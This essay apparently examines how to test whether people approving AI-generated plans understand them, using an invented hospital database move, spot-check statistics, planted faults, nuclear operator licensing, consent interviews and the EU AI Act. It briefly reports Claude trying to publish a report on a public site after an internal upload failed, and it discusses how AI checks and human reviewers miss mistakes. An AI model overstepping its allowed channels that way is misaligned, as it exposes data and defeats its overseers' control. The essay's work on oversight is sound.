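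Examining someone on a single plan is easier than examining them on a whole field such as surgery. Suppose the plan rests on 12 assumptions, such as that the freeze stops every order, and the reviewer has misunderstood one of them. An examiner who asks about four at random has a 1 in 3 chance of finding the mistake, and one who asks about all 12 is certain to find it. If the practice of surgery rests on 1,200 such points, four random questions have a 1 in 300 chance of finding a particular gap, and no examination could cover every point.

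Somebody has to list every assumption in a plan, though, before a questioner can ask about them all. The problem at the hospital went unnoticed because nobody had written down the assumption that every device would be online during the freeze.

### Random spot checks

The hospital could question reviewers about a random 5% of their approvals. With 40 plans a day, that means two sessions totaling half an hour. Reviewers wouldn't know which plans the hospital had picked until after signing, so they would have to prepare for all of them. The hospital would hold each selected plan until its session was over.

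Whether the checks make people study depends on the penalty. Suppose studying a plan takes half an hour, and an examiner catches 70% of the people who haven't done it. Someone who skips the study then has a $0.05 \times 0.7 = 3.5\%$ chance of being caught. Skipping saves half an hour every time, so it pays unless the penalty costs the reviewer more than

$$\frac{0.5 \text{ hours}}{0.05 \times 0.7} \approx 14.3 \text{ hours}$$

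| Share of approvals examined | Chance of catching someone who skips | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 71 hours |
| 5% | 3.5% | 14 hours |
| 10% | 7% | 7 hours |
| 20% | 14% | 4 hours |

A 14-hour penalty, such as two days of retraining, would be easier to justify if examiners never failed anyone by mistake. Suppose 10 of every 100 reviewers don't understand what they approve, and examiners fail seven of those 10 but also nine of the 90 who do understand. Then only seven of the 16 reviewers who fail lack understanding.

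These mistakes also weaken the deterrent, because studying no longer guarantees a pass. The penalty needed rises to about 17 hours. A conscientious reviewer who approves ten plans a day would be examined every other day on average and wrongly penalized about once every 20 working days, which would probably lead many to ask for another job.

Failing two sessions with different examiners is much stronger evidence that a reviewer lacks understanding than failing one. If the two results are independent, about five of the seven reviewers who rightly failed the first session fail again, but only about one of the nine who failed it by mistake. So roughly 84% of those who fail twice lack understanding, and retesting adds only 16 sessions for every 100. The penalty would have to rise again, to about 21 hours, but an innocent reviewer would suffer it only once in 200 working days. The results won't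 be fully independent, though, because a reviewer who freezes in front of one examiner may freeze in front of the next.

Penalties won't deter reviewers from approving a plan they wrongly believe they understand. Questioning might still help these reviewers, since people tend to become less confident in their understanding when they have to explain how something works.

#### Measuring how many reviewers would fail

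Random checks can also show how common the problem is. If 5% of all approvals would fail an examination, 60 random checks would produce no failures only about 4.6% of the time ($0.95^{60}$). So 60 passes in a row are good evidence that the failure rate is below about 5%. At two checks a day, this takes 30 working days. Similar evidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 passes in a row, or 150 working days.

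The failure rate can differ from the share of reviewers who don't understand what they approve. If examiners miss 30% of the people who don't understand, a failure rate just under 5% could mean that up to 7% lack understanding. A perfect record may also be a bad sign. If examiners fail 10% of competent people by mistake, the chance that 60 competent reviewers would all pass is only about 1 in 560. A hospital that sees 60 straight passes should therefore check whether its examiners ever fail anyone.

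Spot checks are unlikely to stop any particular bad plan. If reviewers misunderstand four of the 40 plans they approve each day, questioning them about a random 5% of plans would catch about one misunderstood plan a week. The hospital would do better to question reviewers about every irreversible plan and use random checks for the rest.

### When no examiner knows the right answer

The most serious objection to the proposal is that the examiner has to know the answers. An examiner who doesn't know the hospital's equipment can ask somebody who does, but AI systems may produce plans that no person fully understands.

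A simulation can settle some questions without an expert. The examiner could ask what would happen to new orders if copying the data took 12 hours instead of two. After the reviewer makes a prediction, the hospital could check it by running the move on a test system. The examiner doesn't need to know the result in advance, so the question can still be unscripted. This answers the objection well for any question about what would happen, provided the simulation is accurate. But a simulation includes only what its builders thought of. If they left out the handhelds, no orders would be lost in the simulation, and a reviewer who correctly predicted the loss would appear to be wrong.

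The examiner could also put a known fault in the plan. For example, they might change it so that the freeze lifts just before the switch instead of just after it, which would send orders placed in between to the old database. They could then show the reviewer the altered plan, ask whether it would work, and then ask what would happen to an order placed between those two steps.

Anthropic's study used a simple version of this method, showing testers altered prompts that contained dangerous commands. This was safe because only the text on the testers' screens changed, and approving a prompt didn't run the command shown. But the commands were clearly dangerous, so the study mostly tested whether people were paying attention. A test of understanding needs a fault that an attentive reader could miss if they didn't understand the plan.

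Examiners can plant only faults they understand. A reviewer who finds these faults understands the plan about as well as the examiner does, which may not be well enough. If the plan is very complex, the examiner might also make a change that is actually harmless, then fail a reviewer who correctly approves it. Planting faults is therefore a good way to catch reviewers who haven't engaged with the plan at all, but it doesn't add to what anyone knows about the plan.

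An AI examiner might understand more of the plan than any person does, but it may make the same mistakes as the AI system that wrote the plan. Suppose 10% of plans contain a serious mistake. An examiner that misses a fifth of these leaves 2% of plans with an unnoticed mistake. An examiner that shares the planner's blind spots might miss four fifths and leave 8%. It might even fail a reviewer who had found the problem with the handhelds, because it would have missed that problem, as the planner did.

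Drexler's model calls for diverse and independent evaluators, which would reduce this risk. Using systems from different companies may help, but only to the extent that their mistakes differ.

Anthropic's results show that an AI check can do much better than people at some tasks. Its automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only six that it allowed, so adding their judgement would have raised the total from 937 to 943. But these commands were planted for the study, so the results don't show how well the check catches mistakes that Claude makes itself. Anthropic describes three such catches from its own work, including one where Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead. Because the company chose these examples, they can't show how often the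 check misses a mistake.

A more basic difficulty is that an AI examiner able to see a flaw in the plan could report it without questioning the reviewer first. Questioning a person is most useful on matters that people should decide, such as how long a ward can safely wait for a missing drug order. An examiner can ask about these even when nobody can follow all the technical details. But good answers show only that the reviewer understands what the plan puts at risk, not that they understand the plan itself.

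### Licensing nuclear operators in the United States

Tests for nuclear reactor operators already combine simulation, planted faults and follow-up questions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires people to score at least 80% on a written examination and pass a practical operating test before they may operate a reactor, according to its *Examination Schedule and Results*. In the usual operating test, described in Bundy and Stephen's *Overview of Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors*, a new applicant performs 15 set tasks and works through two or three scenarios in a simulated control room. Some of the tasks include an equipment failure that affects the outcome, so following the usual steps from memory isn't enough.

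NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors*, also known as NUREG-1021, sets rules for the follow-up questions:

- They must relate to something the applicant did, failed to do or said during the test.
- Examiners should keep questions during a scenario to a minimum, and preferably wait until they have frozen the simulator.
- Applicants may consult diagrams and procedures when a question asks them to apply their knowledge, and may draw a sketch to help them answer.
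- Examiners must write down every follow-up question and the answer.

Senior applicants also have to explain how the plant's technical rules applied to each event in a scenario. The examiner starts without hinting at which events matter, and asks more detailed questions only if the explanation reveals a problem. This would suit the hospital well, where the examiner could ask the reviewer to go through the plan and say where an order might get lost, and mention handhelds only if the reviewer didn't.

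An applicant must pass at least 12 of the 15 tasks. Completing a task correctly normally earns a pass, but the examiner may still fail an applicant whose answers show a severe lack of understanding. This rule directly addresses rehearsed understanding, because a correct performance alone is not sufficient evidence that the applicant understands. Under the standards, applicants also don't have to understand a scenario instantly and can pause to work out what is happening.

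Examiners have good sources for their answers in the plant's procedures and the simulator's records, but they can still get an answer wrong. NRC's *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Effectiveness Review* (2024) describes a written question about how a temperature sensor behaves when its circuit breaks. The question came from a national question bank and assumed a simple circuit, but the plant used a more complex one that behaved differently. The examiners learned this from comments after the examination. A hospital reviewer should likewise be able to challenge the expected answer, especially if an AI system supplied it.

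The review covers 82 examinations between April 2022 and June 2024. Of the applicants, 97.5% passed the written part, 99.7% passed the operating test and 97.1% passed overall. Applicants train for one to two years beforehand, so the test could be hard despite the high pass rates. Because almost nobody failed the operating test, which includes the follow-up questions, the results don't show that those questions catch people with rehearsed answers.

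Bundy and Stephen report that the agency estimates 48 of these examinations a year at 714 hours each, or about 34,000 hours in total. According to the review, 74 examinations covered 883 applicants, about 12 per examination, so each applicant takes roughly 60 hours of the agency's time. A licence lasts six years, so this works out to about ten hours per applicant per year. Questioning one reviewer about 40 plans would take ten hours in a single day.

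One examination can be enough for six years because the reactor stays much the same and operators keep training in between. A hospital could license its reviewers similarly, by testing whether they know its equipment and can find faults in practice plans. The hospital would still have to check whether they understood each important new plan.

### Interviews about consent to treatment

Doctors sometimes need to find out whether a patient can make a particular decision, which is closer to the hospital's problem than a professional licence is. *The MacCAT-T* (1997) introduced an interview for this purpose, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment. It covers four abilities:

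1. Understanding the illness and the recommended treatment.
2. Reasoning about the risks and benefits of the options.
3. Appreciating how all this applies to the patient's own situation.
4. Expressing a choice.

The interviewer gives the patient information about their own diagnosis and treatment, then asks about it. The topics are fixed, but *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* notes that the tool also guides clinicians to explore how patients are thinking. A patient could name a side effect from memory, but would find it harder to compare two treatments and say how each would affect their everyday life.

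The original study interviewed 40 people recently admitted to hospital with schizophrenia or a related disorder and 40 similar people without mental illness. On average, the patients understood and reasoned less well, but many did as well as the comparison group. A diagnosis was therefore a poor substitute for questioning each patient. A job title may be an equally poor guide to whether a reviewer understands a plan.

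In a later London study, two researchers separately interviewed the same 55 psychiatric patients within about a week of each other. They used the MacCAT-T interview, which took around 20 minutes, and an ordinary clinical interview. In 91% of cases, they agreed on whether the patient could make the decision. Their kappa was 0.82, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

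That is far better than the estimate for a ten-minute medical viva, and it supports the idea that one decision is easier to examine than a whole profession. But the researchers judged that nearly half of the patients couldn't make the decision, so the patients varied widely. Hospital staff who approve plans are probably much more alike. Only 55 of the 127 patients approached completed both interviews, and those whom staff considered too disturbed took no part.

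The London study also asked senior clinicians to judge the patients from transcripts. Their average agreement with the interviewer was 0.60 when they had only the transcript, and 0.84 for a second set of interviews that came with a short summary of each patient's history, though by then the clinicians had also had more practice. For the difficult cases, they said it would have been important to ask questions outside the set interview and to see the patient again. They also thought they had probably been too ready to accept that patients understood if they agreed to treatment. The hospital's examiner could make the same mistake with a reviewer who approves a plan that everyone wants to go ahead.

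UCSF's *3-Item version of the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research* is a much shorter interview for people deciding whether to take part in research. It covers only a study's purpose, risks and benefits, and includes instructions for dealing with vague answers or signs of misunderstanding. Three questions would be practical for frequent approvals, but reviewers would soon have answers ready, so most of the value would come from the examiner's follow-up questions.

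To consent to a drug, patients need to understand what it may do to them and what the alternatives are, but not how it works. A similar standard for AI plans would let reviewers approve plans whose inner workings nobody can follow, as long as they understood the risks and knew how to stop the plan. This is more practical than requiring full understanding, but the comparison with medicine is imperfect. Patients can rely on drug trials and on a doctor who has seen the treatment before, while the hospital may have only the AI system's own account of what could go wrong.

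### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act has rules on human oversight, but they don't require anything like a viva. Article 14 requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, override or stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

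These rules mainly cover whether a system makes understanding possible, and they don't require anyone to check whether a particular overseer has understood a particular plan. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Records of live questioning would be good evidence of competence, but an organisation might reasonably expect a training certificate to be enough.

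The oversight rules don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed the obligations to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, education and policing. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the amendment didn't change the human oversight duties. For high-risk AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the obligations now apply from August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

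The invented hospital's planning system might not count as high-risk. Moving a database isn't one of the uses in Annex III, and a system that plans the move probably isn't a medical device. In that case, Article 14 wouldn't apply to it even after 2028, and the hospital would have to decide for itself whether to question its reviewers.
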